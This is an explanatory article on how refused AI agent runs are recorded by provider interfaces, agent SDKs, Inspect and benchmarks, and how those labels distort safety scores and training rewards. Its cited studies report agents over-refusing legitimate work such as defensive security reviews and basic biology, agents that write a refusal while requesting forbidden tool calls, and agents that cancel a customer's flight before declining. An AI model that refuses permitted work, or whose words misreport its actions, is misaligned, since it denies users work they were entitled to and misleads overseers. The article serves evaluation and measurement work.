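# How success and failure labels on refused agent runs distort safety metrics and training signals

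## How agent runs end, and why two labels are too few

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running code or sending email, as well as by writing answers. The model only reads and produces text, so a second piece of software, called the harness or scaffold, gives it the task, carries out the actions it requests (known as tool calls), returns the results and keeps a record. According to the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model requests one or more tool calls each turn until it writes a reply with none, which ends the loop. Fixing the failing tests in a small code project could take four turns: one to run the tests, one to read the files, one to edit them and test again, and a last one to report.

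A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term "trial", and papers on training use "episode" or "rollout". When a run ends, the harness or a grading program stores an outcome label, which in many systems can only be success or failure.

This label is used to measure agents and can also be used to train them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one, and an agent's score is usually the share of its runs labelled as successes. Companies that operate agents can track much the same figure on a dashboard. The label can also shape the next model through reinforcement learning, which gives each run a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that behaviour like that in the better-rewarded runs becomes more likely. If the reward comes from the outcome label, the model learns to do more of whatever is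 labelled a success.

Two labels work well enough for a run in which the agent tried to do the job, but they fit badly when the model declined the job or a safeguard stopped the run. A safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the model, which developers train to turn down certain requests. When the model does so, usually in ordinary text with an apology and perhaps a reason, it is called a model refusal. A safeguard block comes from a component outside the model, such as a classifier or a permission rule that forbids a certain command. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier as a smaller AI system that detects requests in a protected area or harmful output.

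Blocks are rare overall but very common in some subject areas. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In biology, however, the company chose to block almost every query and pass it to a less capable model. An August update cut these biology diversions by about 85%. A biology benchmark run through the public product before that update would mostly have measured the less capable model.

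### The ways a run can stop

A run can end in at least nine ways.

- The agent completes the task. Its own report is weak evidence of this. In Anthropic's example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.
- The agent attempts the task and fails, for instance by submitting a wrong answer or code that does not pass the tests.
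- The model refuses, either at once or after many turns of work.
- A safeguard blocks the request or the output. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can step in before the model has written anything or partway through the reply, and developers should then throw the fragment away. The user may have done nothing to provoke it: Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and other material that the model reads. Some systems then send the request to a second model, an arrangement called fallback, and the run carries on.
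- A permission rule denies a tool call. This often does not end the run. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and typically tries another route or reports that it cannot proceed.
- The user says no. Harnesses can ask a person to approve certain actions, and a person may turn one down because it is dangerous, or because they have changed their mind.
- The agent hands the task over to a person, as when a customer asks for a refund larger than the agent has authority to grant.
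- The budget runs out. Operators cap the number of turns, the money or the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).
- Something crashes, such as the harness, the network or a tool.

Real runs do not always fit one of these headings. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reviewed transcripts of models released between February 2024 and May 2025 attempting cybersecurity puzzles. Some models never refused outright. They made a first attempt, then declared the puzzle impossible or asked the user for help, and called no more tools. Another model entered its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, so the software could only check them against the correct answer. The institute could distinguish these cases from genuine failures to solve the puzzle only by reading the transcripts.

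A model can also refuse and then relent. For that reason, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) uses four classes instead of yes and no: no refusal; partial refusal, where the agent shows some reluctance but makes real progress; indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so; and critical refusal, where it persistently declines and never attempts the task. It is worse when an agent acts first and refuses later. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that some agents cancelled a customer's flight, then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and only then declined to continue. If such a run is labelled "refused", a reader may assume the agent did nothing, when it actually left the customer without a flight.

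A refused run is one that ended or stopped short because the model declined or a safeguard blocked it. A run with a denied tool call counts as refused only if the agent never got past the denial. Runs that end because of a user's denial, a handover, an exhausted budget or a crash are not refused runs, but a two-label system still has to mark each of them as a success or a failure.

### Will not, does not know, cannot

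Agent runs that end with "I can't help with that" may have stopped for different reasons. Suppose an agent is asked to find someone's phone number. If the person is a private individual, the model may decline to protect their privacy, which is a safety refusal. If the person does not exist, a model that declines because there is no number to find is abstaining, because the answer is unknown or unknowable and would be harmless to give if it existed. If the harness provides no way to search, the agent is unable to do the task.

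In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched requests of this sort, with a real and sensitive target in one version and a fictional or otherwise unsupported one in the other, and examined the internal activity of six models. Abstention and safety refusal shared a good part of their internal mechanism. The researchers compared the directions in which the two kinds of refusal shift a model's internal state, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The score was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where the directions agreed most. Features specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later layers. The two kinds of refusal therefore share more than stock phrases, and a detector that finds refusals well may still be poor at sorting them by cause.

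*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into two main branches, those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. Later schemes are more detailed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates replies that claim inability, replies that cite the provider's rules, and replies that call the request itself wrong. It also has a category for replies that give no reason, as does *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. This category is necessary because in about 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, the only response was an error indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request. Stated reasons can also be wrong, since a model that claims inability may be able to do the task. The label should therefore rest on what the agent had access to as well as on what it wrote.

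"Abstention" has no settled meaning. Liu and colleagues apply it to any case where an agent rightly holds back, including cases where acting would be harmful. The narrower sense is more useful for reading logs, because different reasons for stopping call for different remedies. An agent that lacked a tool needs the tool. One that abstained may need better information, or may have been right that none exists. It makes sense to ask whether the safeguards are too strict only when the agent refused for safety reasons.

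### Four cells

For safety refusals, it matters both whether the agent refused and whether it should have, which gives four possible outcomes. tairc's *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* sets out the same four for chat models. The table adds what a developer would want to do about each.

| | The agent should have refused | The agent should have done the task |
|---|---|---|
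| The agent refused | Right refusal. Keep this behaviour. | Over-refusal. Loosen the safeguard or retrain the model. |
| The agent attempted the task | Harmful compliance. Tighten the safeguard or retrain the model. | Legitimate attempt. Grade the work, and improve the agent's skill where it fell short. |

If the table is reduced to success and failure, counting every refusal as a failure groups correct refusals with over-refusals and botched work. A developer who tries to reduce failures will then push the agent to attempt tasks it should refuse. If every refusal counts as a success instead, over-refusals are hidden among the finished tasks, and the easiest way to raise the score is to refuse more. As tairc points out, a model that refuses everything can get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests.

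The bottom row can also mislead, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails has caused no harm, so a safety test that measures only damage will pass it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint project of the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that fails at its task may look safe because it never got far enough to leak private data. They add that an overcautious agent can score badly for reasons unrelated to data safety.

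The columns are harder to fill in than the rows. A transcript usually shows whether the agent refused, but whether it should have depends on a policy that someone has to write down beforehand, and the right answer may differ between a public chatbot and a security laboratory. For example, Anthropic's biology classifiers deliberately block some requests that are very likely harmless, because the company considers missing a dangerous request far worse than blocking a harmless one. A student whose homework question is blocked could fairly call it an over-refusal, and the company could fairly say the safeguard worked as intended, so a log should include the standard used to label it.

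### One hundred runs

An invented example shows how much the choice of label can matter. In 100 runs, an agent completes the task 60 times, tries and fails 20 times, and refuses on safety grounds 20 times. A reviewer judges that 8 of the refusals were right and 12 were wrong. For simplicity, all 80 attempted tasks are legitimate, so there are no cases of harmful compliance.

The success rate of this agent depends on what happens to the refusals:

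| Treatment of the 20 refused runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as successes | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 | 75% |

The bottom figure is the conditional success rate, successes divided by runs that did not end in refusal. All three calculations are correct, so two teams with identical logs could publish figures 20 points apart.

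None of the three rates uses the reviewer's split of the 20 refusals into 8 and 12, so the rates would be the same if all 20 had been right or all 20 wrong. But an agent that wrongly refuses 20 legitimate tasks is much worse than one that refuses 20 dangerous ones.

A fairer measure is the share of the 100 runs that the agent handled as it should have, which is 68% (60 completed tasks plus 8 right refusals). Each treatment of the refusals instead relies on an unchecked assumption about how many were right. Counting them all as failures gives the correct share only if every refusal was wrong, and counting them all as successes gives it only if every refusal was right. Leaving them out also makes an assumption, because it produces the same 75% as treating 15 of the 20 refusals as right, when the reviewer found 8.

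## What the software records when a run is refused

A refusal passes through several layers of software. The model provider returns a reply, the harness turns it into a result for the run, and an evaluation framework or dashboard turns that result into a score. Each layer has its own fields, so a refusal that is clearly marked in one layer can be missing from the next.

### The provider's reply

Each time a harness needs the model's next step, it sends a web request, and the provider's server returns a status code. A code of 200 means the server handled the request normally, while codes in the 400s and 500s mean there was an error. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request, the code is still 200. The block is recorded in the reply's stop_reason field, which reads "refusal" when a classifier has stepped in and "end_turn" when the model has finished normally. Anthropic's *Handle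 streaming refusals* warns developers that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these refusals.

Refusals also take two other forms. Input that fails a validation or copyright check produces a 400 error. When the model itself declines, it returns a standard text response, with no code to distinguish it from an answer. A monitor that counts errors will therefore include failed input checks but miss classifier blocks and model refusals.

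Other Anthropic services label refusals differently. When developers send requests as a batch, a refused request comes back as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", the same value as a normal finish. Anthropic tells developers to check the stop_details field as well, but it can also be empty on a refused turn. If the stop reason is "end_turn" and stop_details is empty, developers can't detect the refusal from these two fields.

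When stop_details is filled in, it can name the policy area behind the block. Anthropic lists five areas, which are cyber harm, biological harm, a general category for other harms, help with building competing AI models (which the company's commercial terms restrict), and attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning. A harness can trigger the last one by accident, and a common cause is a field named "reasoning" in the required output format. A benchmark with such a field could collect refusals on harmless tasks, and rewording the prompt would fix this.

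Anthropic says that if a harness leaves the blocked turn in the conversation and continues, further refusals will follow. A dashboard that counts refused requests may then show twenty refusals for a run that went wrong once.

### The result of the run

Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, ends each run with a result message. The message's subtype is either "success" or one of four errors: too many turns, too much money spent, repeated failure to produce output in the required format, or a breakdown during execution. Refusals have no subtype of their own, and according to Anthropic's current Python reference, a refused run usually gets "success".

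Other fields in the same message indicate failure, with is_error set to true and stop_reason set to "refusal". The terminal_reason field, meant to explain why the loop ended, is little help because it can read "completed" or "api_error" on a refused run. If the developer used the library's simplest function, the refusal also raises an exception. A program with no code to handle that exception will crash, even though the log can record the run as a success.

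Anthropic's advice on which field to read is inconsistent. The Python reference recommends checking stop_reason first when telling failures apart, and an earlier guide also recommended it for detecting refusals. But the agent loop guide tells developers to check the subtype to find out whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. Developers who follow only that guide will count classifier blocks and wrong answers as successes, because the subtype shows only that the loop ended without one of the four errors.

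### When a second model answers

Fallback to another model makes a refusal harder to see because the run continues. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The final reply has a status code of 200, the stop reason "end_turn" and an empty stop_details. The refusal is still detectable because the model field names Opus 4.8, a marker in the content shows the handover, and a list of attempts includes both models.

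For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers can send follow-up requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, to avoid an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. No model declines those turns, so they have no handover marker. An agent that trips a classifier on its second turn could run its remaining forty turns on the second model, with only one refusal on record. A developer who logs only the name of the requested model would credit that model with all forty turns.

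Fallback can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the server returns the original refusal. The refusal rate of an agent with fallback can therefore rise on a busy day even if the tasks and the classifier haven't changed.

### OpenAI, Azure and agent frameworks

OpenAI's Responses interface marks a filtered reply as incomplete. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* lists two reasons a reply can be incomplete, "max_output_tokens" and "content_filter", so a blocked reply has the same status as one that reached its token limit. Individual messages have a status of "in_progress", "completed" or "incomplete", according to OpenAI's description of the response format, so a polite refusal that the model finished writing would count as completed. OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletionContentPartRefusal* describes a separate content type for the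 model's own refusal messages. Anthropic's format stores such messages as ordinary text.

Developers can learn little about the cause of a refusal from the "content_filter" label. Muru S (2026), in *Responses API with MCP Tool attached to o3-deep-research is failed*, described an agent on Microsoft's Azure cloud that searched a company's internal documents for some time and then ended as "incomplete" because of the content filter. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a post on OpenAI's forum about the same problem, the developer said that some inputs worked, found nothing in the documents that might have triggered the filter, and asked how to see what had.

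A company that runs agents on both providers' models could find the same kind of block recorded as a success for one and an incomplete reply for the other. Agent frameworks, which give developers a common interface to several providers, can translate the labels, but the people who build the frameworks still have to decide what the labels mean. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes an option in the Pydantic AI framework that turns every filtered reply into an error, even when the provider has returned some text. The option is off by default.

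### How Inspect scores a refusal

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs an agent on a set of tasks and passes each finished attempt to a scorer. It translates Anthropic's "refusal" into the stop reason "content_filter". By default, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it then handles the refusal like any other model output. The agent stops, the scorer looks for an answer, and the run typically scores zero, as it would if the agent had tried and failed.

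With the fail_on_refusal option, Inspect instead marks a refused run as an error and records the model and the refusal category. Inspect by default halts when any sample has an error, so using this option alone stops the whole evaluation at the first refusal. An evaluator who wants the remaining results has to add a second setting that lets the evaluation continue. Some refusals can still go undetected if a third-party harness runs inside the same process and has code that catches every kind of error, because the refusal error then never reaches Inspect.

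Inspect can also retry a refused request. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* says that requests near a filter's decision boundary may get through on a second or third attempt. With N retries, fail_on_refusal records an error only after N + 1 refusals in a row. If a filter blocked a request half the time, independently on each attempt, three retries would cut the recorded refusals from 50% to about 6% (0.5⁴). Retries probably do much less in practice, since Anthropic says that a model usually refuses again when sent the same request. The number of retries still matters when comparing results, because Inspect's "deep agent" retries three times by default and its standard agent does not retry.

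These options apply only when the stop reason is "content_filter". If the model refuses in ordinary text without calling a tool, the standard agent treats this as an oversight and sends a message asking the model to proceed using its best judgement. The model may then comply or keep refusing until the budget runs out.

Inspect keeps fairly complete records when fallback is switched on. Each reply shows which model was requested and which one answered, and each run has a count of fallbacks that an analyst can filter on. UK AISI says that Anthropic's interface does not report the category of a refusal once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic's own example shows the category in the handover marker. An evaluator who needs the category should check a real log.

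Results also depend on where the model runs. Inspect supports fallback only through Anthropic's interface. If an evaluator reaches the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Azure, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting. A blocked task would typically score zero there, while through Anthropic's interface it would receive the second model's score.

### One refusal, several counts

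Suppose an agent makes ten runs, with no retries or fallback. It solves seven tasks, gets two wrong and refuses one. The table shows what different counters would record, depending on whether the refusal came from a classifier or the model declined in ordinary text.

| Counter | Classifier block | Model declines in text |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests with an error code | 0 errors | 0 errors |
| Agent SDK, subtype "success" | 10 successes | 10 successes |
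| Agent SDK, is_error true | 1 error | 0 errors |
| Inspect, default settings | 7 of 10 correct, 0 errors | 7 of 10 correct, 0 errors |
| Inspect, fail_on_refusal on and evaluation continues | 7 of 9 correct, 1 error | 7 of 10 correct, 0 errors |

The classifier block counts as a success if the developer reads the subtype, and as an error if they read is_error. Under Inspect's default settings, it counts as a third failure alongside the two wrong answers, rather than as a success or an error. The figure of 7 out of 9 assumes that the evaluator leaves runs with errors unscored. The refusal in text is never recorded as an error, so only someone who reads the text will find it.

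The company Caura.ai ran into the first of these problems with its own benchmark, in which models grade one another's answers. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (Caura.ai, 2026) reports that the company's software logged all 110 calls to Claude Fable 5 as successful. Staff then sent the suspicious questions again and kept the stop reason, which the software had been discarding. They found four empty refusals to basic biology questions, such as how a cell divides. In the next round, the software listed six blank answers from the model separately but still included their scores, about 1 out of 10, in the model's average. Caura.ai had not confirmed how many of the six were biology refusals.

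### Finding refusals in text

Providers' codes do not cover refusals in ordinary text, so evaluators must detect these another way. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three methods: searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", using a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general-purpose model to act as a judge. Phrase matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it finds only the wordings on its list. The ready-made classifiers were trained on generic examples, so they may miss refusals worded in a particular product's style.

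Phrase matching can miss a large share of refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models, and the human consensus was that 94 were refusals. A list of 31 phrases caught only 53 of these, mostly missing replies that declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged about four other replies. An evaluator relying on the list would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of the human figure of 47%. A model trained to detect refusals caught 87 of the 94 and wrongly flagged about 13 other replies, which gives a rate of 50%. This is close to the human figure partly because the missed refusals and wrongly flagged replies offset each other.

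*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap on 450 prompts, a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. Phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed on 96.3%. A detector's accuracy on one set of models and prompts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so evaluators need to check a sample of their own transcripts by hand.

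Missed refusals can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian model on 218 harmful requests. They checked the replies against a list of refusal phrases and found no match in six, which suggested a compliance rate of 2.8%. When they read the six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure, a rate of about 0.5%.

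A judge model can follow more flexible rules, but someone has to write them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge written rulings for borderline cases. A reply counted as a refusal if it deflected the request without offering any substance, or if it stayed on the harmful topic but left out the details someone could act on. A reply that only asked for missing information was "ambiguous". Other evaluators could reasonably decide differently. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a project of government AI institutes, an agent passed an underspecified task if it asked for clarification where this was needed to finish safely, and failed if it refused outright. Human reviewers could mark a run "NA" when a technical fault made it impossible to assess, but the judge models' instructions did not include that option.

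### What 6,390 transcripts contained

The UK AI Security Institute's transcript study shows how these methods work together on agents. The institute gave nine models ten attempts each at 71 cybersecurity puzzles, or 6,390 runs in all. In each run, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text and submit it through a tool. The institute refers to the models by codes such as B4.

B4 put its refusals into the submission tool. UK AISI noticed this when it read a sample of failed runs by hand, and then used transcript length to see how common it was. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in these long transcripts were variants of an apology and a refusal. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. Anyone reading the log without the text would have seen what looked like an unusually persistent agent making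 thousands of wrong guesses. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried.

A phrase search supported this finding. A standard refusal sentence appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. A notice about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. These figures count every transcript containing the phrase at least once. They do not measure how many of B5's runs ended in refusal, because an agent can receive a policy notice and continue working.

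The institute also used a language model to label individual messages, which helped identify agents that gave up after a first attempt, a pattern it calls soft refusal. On ten puzzles that no model solved, three models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The harness replied to any message without a tool call with an instruction to continue, so these exchanges also used up the budget.

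The message labels showed almost no refusals for B5, which seems to conflict with the phrase search, but the two methods measured different things. The phrase search checked for at least one occurrence in a whole transcript, while the labelling measured the share of messages, and only on a small selection of tasks. B5 also wrote no commentary in more than three quarters of its messages, so the labelling model had little text to classify. The institute did not validate the labels and describes its scanning method as rudimentary, so the soft-refusal figures are rougher than the finding about B4.

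### Refusing in words while calling the tool

All of these detectors mainly check what the model writes, but an agent's actions may not match its words. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They gave each model simulated tools, along with prompts designed to make it misuse those tools. A run counted as a "GAP" case if the model's final text contained a refusal and no private data, but the model had requested at least one forbidden tool call.

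This happened with every model. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs fell into this category, about 5% of all runs under those instructions. The rate was much higher when the instructions encouraged tool use. In that case, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also requested a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%.

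These figures count attempts, some of which had no effect. In a third of the runs, enforcement software blocked forbidden calls, and a run would still count as a GAP case if the model tried a call, was denied and then told the user it could not help. Some calls may have been exploratory. The rules for spotting forbidden calls also wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate control runs. The refusal detector relied on phrase patterns and mostly erred by undercounting refusals. In 135 of its 140 disagreements with a judge model, the judge model identified a refusal that the patterns had missed. The study is good evidence that a refusal in the final message does not show that the agent did nothing, but weaker evidence of how often real harm would follow.

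*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar mismatch in seven smaller open-weight models. The researchers asked each model to use a given web page for a harmful purpose. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page changes nothing in the outside world, so it matters less than making a payment or deleting a file. Mistral-7B showed the reverse problem. It rarely fetched the page, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would have rated it fairly safe, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5% of the cases where it did not fetch the page.

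Chat tests also don't reliably predict what a model will do with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of the same requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run. The two runs were separate and worded somewhat differently, so these figures don't show that a model refused and acted in the same run. The model with the lowest rate called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

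To detect runs in which an agent both refuses and completes a harmful action, a log has to link each run's text to its tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that separate totals for refusals and harmful actions are not enough. If a model refuses in 40% of runs and completes a harmful action in 50%, the two groups could have no runs in common, or every refusal could have come with a harmful action. The log should also keep the order of events, since an agent may refuse only after it has acted.

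### When the judge refuses

Judge models can also refuse when the material they grade triggers their safeguards. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers to a Portuguese benchmark whose safety category had six questions. On two of them, the judge refused to give a score, whatever answer it was grading. The refusals came back as normal replies with the stop reason "refusal", and the reporting software averaged the remaining four scores with no indication that two were missing. The researchers found the same gap in all eight of the project's existing reports for that benchmark. They now print the number of scored answers beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately.

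When a judge refuses, software can drop the question or record an error for the whole run. Inspect records an error if fail_on_refusal applies to the whole evaluation, even if the agent did its job, unless the evaluator exempts the judge. Petri, a tool in which one model tests another, can use an additional model to check that the test looks realistic. If that model refused, the run used to crash. According to release notes from Meridian Labs, Petri now treats the refusal as approval, so the test continues with a step that no model has checked.

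## When capability tests count refusals as failures

A capability test measures how many tasks a model or agent can complete, and most tests give zero to a task that ends without a correct result. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to long professional tasks, such as extracting data from financial filings or animating a 3D figure. An agent that refuses and leaves no output gets the same zero as one whose output is in the wrong format, so a reader cannot tell from the final score whether the agent was unable or unwilling to do the work.

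The scoring rule matters little when refusals are rare, but it mattered a great deal in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Several organisations tested the model and scored the blocked requests differently, so comparing their results shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result.

### Three scores from the same refusals

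Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but without the classifiers, and only approved partners could use it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that when a request to Fable 5 was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. When a request was blocked in the programming interface, which most evaluators used, it was refused unless the evaluator had switched on fallback.

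An evaluator could therefore report three different scores. Let r be the share of tasks that Fable 5 refused, s its success rate on the rest, and f the fallback model's success rate on the refused tasks.

- The zero-scored result counts each refusal as a failure: (1 − r) × s.
- The blended result includes the fallback model's answers: (1 − r) × s + r × f.
- The untouched-task result covers only the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone: s. This is the conditional success rate.

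The blended result exceeds the zero-scored one by r × f, the refusal rate times the fallback model's success rate on the refused tasks. The gap is therefore widest when both rates are high.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release. The model ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks, with a score of 64.9. That score is blended, because Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in place of Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions, and Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's own score.

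Those figures allow a rough estimate of the other two scores. Opus 4.8 scored about 45% on the whole exam. If it did equally well on the 9% of questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting those questions as failures would then have given Fable 5 about 49%, and excluding them would have given it about 54%. Fable 5 would have led Opus 4.8 under any of the three rules.

The choice mattered far more at Vals AI, another testing company. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model refused so often, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that the company ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The Batch's article reports that Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored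 55.56% and ranked 94th.

If both figures come from the same answers, they also put bounds on the refusal rate. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference, and at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. Its success rate on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. A buyer who saw only the 94th place might conclude that Fable 5 was poor at science, when the classifiers had caused nearly all of the fall.

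### Why the overall index barely moved

Vals AI's overall index hardly registered the change. Under the same two rules, it went from 75.14% to 74.92%.

An index is an average, so a fall on one benchmark lowers it in proportion to that benchmark's weight. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, the 37.62-point drop on GPQA Diamond would have lowered the index by 3.8 points. Scoring refusals as zero cannot offset that loss, because it cannot raise the result on any other benchmark. The index fell by 0.22 points in total, so GPQA Diamond carries at most about 0.6% of the weight (0.22 / 37.62) and most likely isn't in the index at all.

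The average difference is small mainly because the index covers work that the classifiers did not block. Vals AI names four benchmarks on which fallback made most of the difference: GPQA, two other broad academic tests and one set of tasks done in a computer terminal. A law firm could reasonably ignore the refusals and go by the index, but the index would mislead a biology laboratory, because the classifiers would block the model on most of the laboratory's work.

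Artificial Analysis's 8% is the same kind of average. On GDPval-AA, its test of everyday professional work, the company recorded fallback on 2% of tasks. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions reflects what its customers ask for, so it is a poor guide to any particular benchmark, because test designers ask hard science questions much more often than the average customer does.

### The figures from Agents' Last Exam

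Agents' Last Exam is the hardest of these cases to interpret, because Fable 5 ran inside Claude Code and could hand over to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The Batch reports that evaluators found refusals on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work, and 22.0% overall.

These numbers are inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the overall pass rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% would require a diverted share of about 15%. The main results table of Sun and colleagues confirms the 22.0% for Claude Code with Fable 5 but does not report untouched and diverted tasks separately. The 35% may count something else, perhaps every task with at least one flagged request across several attempts, but that is a guess. The two pass rates are probably safer to use than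 the 35%.

The discrepancy affects how Fable 5 compares with its predecessor. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks. If the diverted tasks had all scored zero, Fable 5 would have passed about 19% with a diverted share of 15%, which is above Opus 4.8, and about 15% with a share of 35%, which is slightly below it.

The safeguards may not explain the whole gap between 22.8% and 17.6%, because the diverted tasks might have been harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offers slight evidence that they weren't. It passed 24.0% of all tasks, and The Batch's article lists a figure of 23.8% beside Fable 5's result on untouched tasks. If that figure covers the same tasks, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the diverted ones than on the rest. But the public set has only about 150 tasks, so a gap of 5 points among the diverted ones amounts to between one and three tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

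Refusals can also go unidentified when researchers analyze why runs failed. Sun and colleagues used language models to sort the failed runs of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, by cause. Their categories cover gaps in knowledge, poor plans, faulty execution and technical trouble, but not refusals. A refused run would probably be labeled "Incomplete/Abandoned", which the scheme treats as a kind of poor planning and which made up 17% of the failures they classified. A developer might then try to make the agent more persistent when a classifier had stopped it.

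(Agents have improved quickly on this benchmark since June. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* puts the best pass rate on version 1.1 at 45.9%.)

### Leaving the refused tasks out

Fortuin and Fernandez (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, instead excluded refusals from their score comparison. They work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, and ran both models on the same agent tasks without fallback. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 completed. On the remaining 917, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0.

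Scoring the refusals as zero would have given Fable 5 about 90.3 over all 943 tasks. Opus 4.8 would then have ranked higher unless it averaged below about 32 on the 26 extra tasks, which is unlikely given its usual results. The two models were so close that refusals on fewer than 3% of tasks were enough to reverse their order.

Fortuin and Fernandez disclose that they excluded refused tasks and call the exclusion the most revealing part of their comparison. The refused tasks included four defensive security reviews, one of them for a small web application before its launch, and five routine bioinformatics jobs. A team that needs such reviews would find the comparison that scores refusals as zero more useful than the published one.

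Excluding refused tasks becomes harder to defend as refusals increase. In September 2026 LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran the newer Claude Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks. On one, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it could not easily compare Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 numerically, because the few remaining tasks differed in difficulty from the full set. It instead described particular improvements in the model's reasoning.

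### Scores that change with the safeguards

Anthropic could change the classifiers at any time, so each score applies to a particular version of the safeguards as well as to a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, then re-released it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark, with blocked requests going to Opus 4.8. The score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, though Fable 5 still ranked first.

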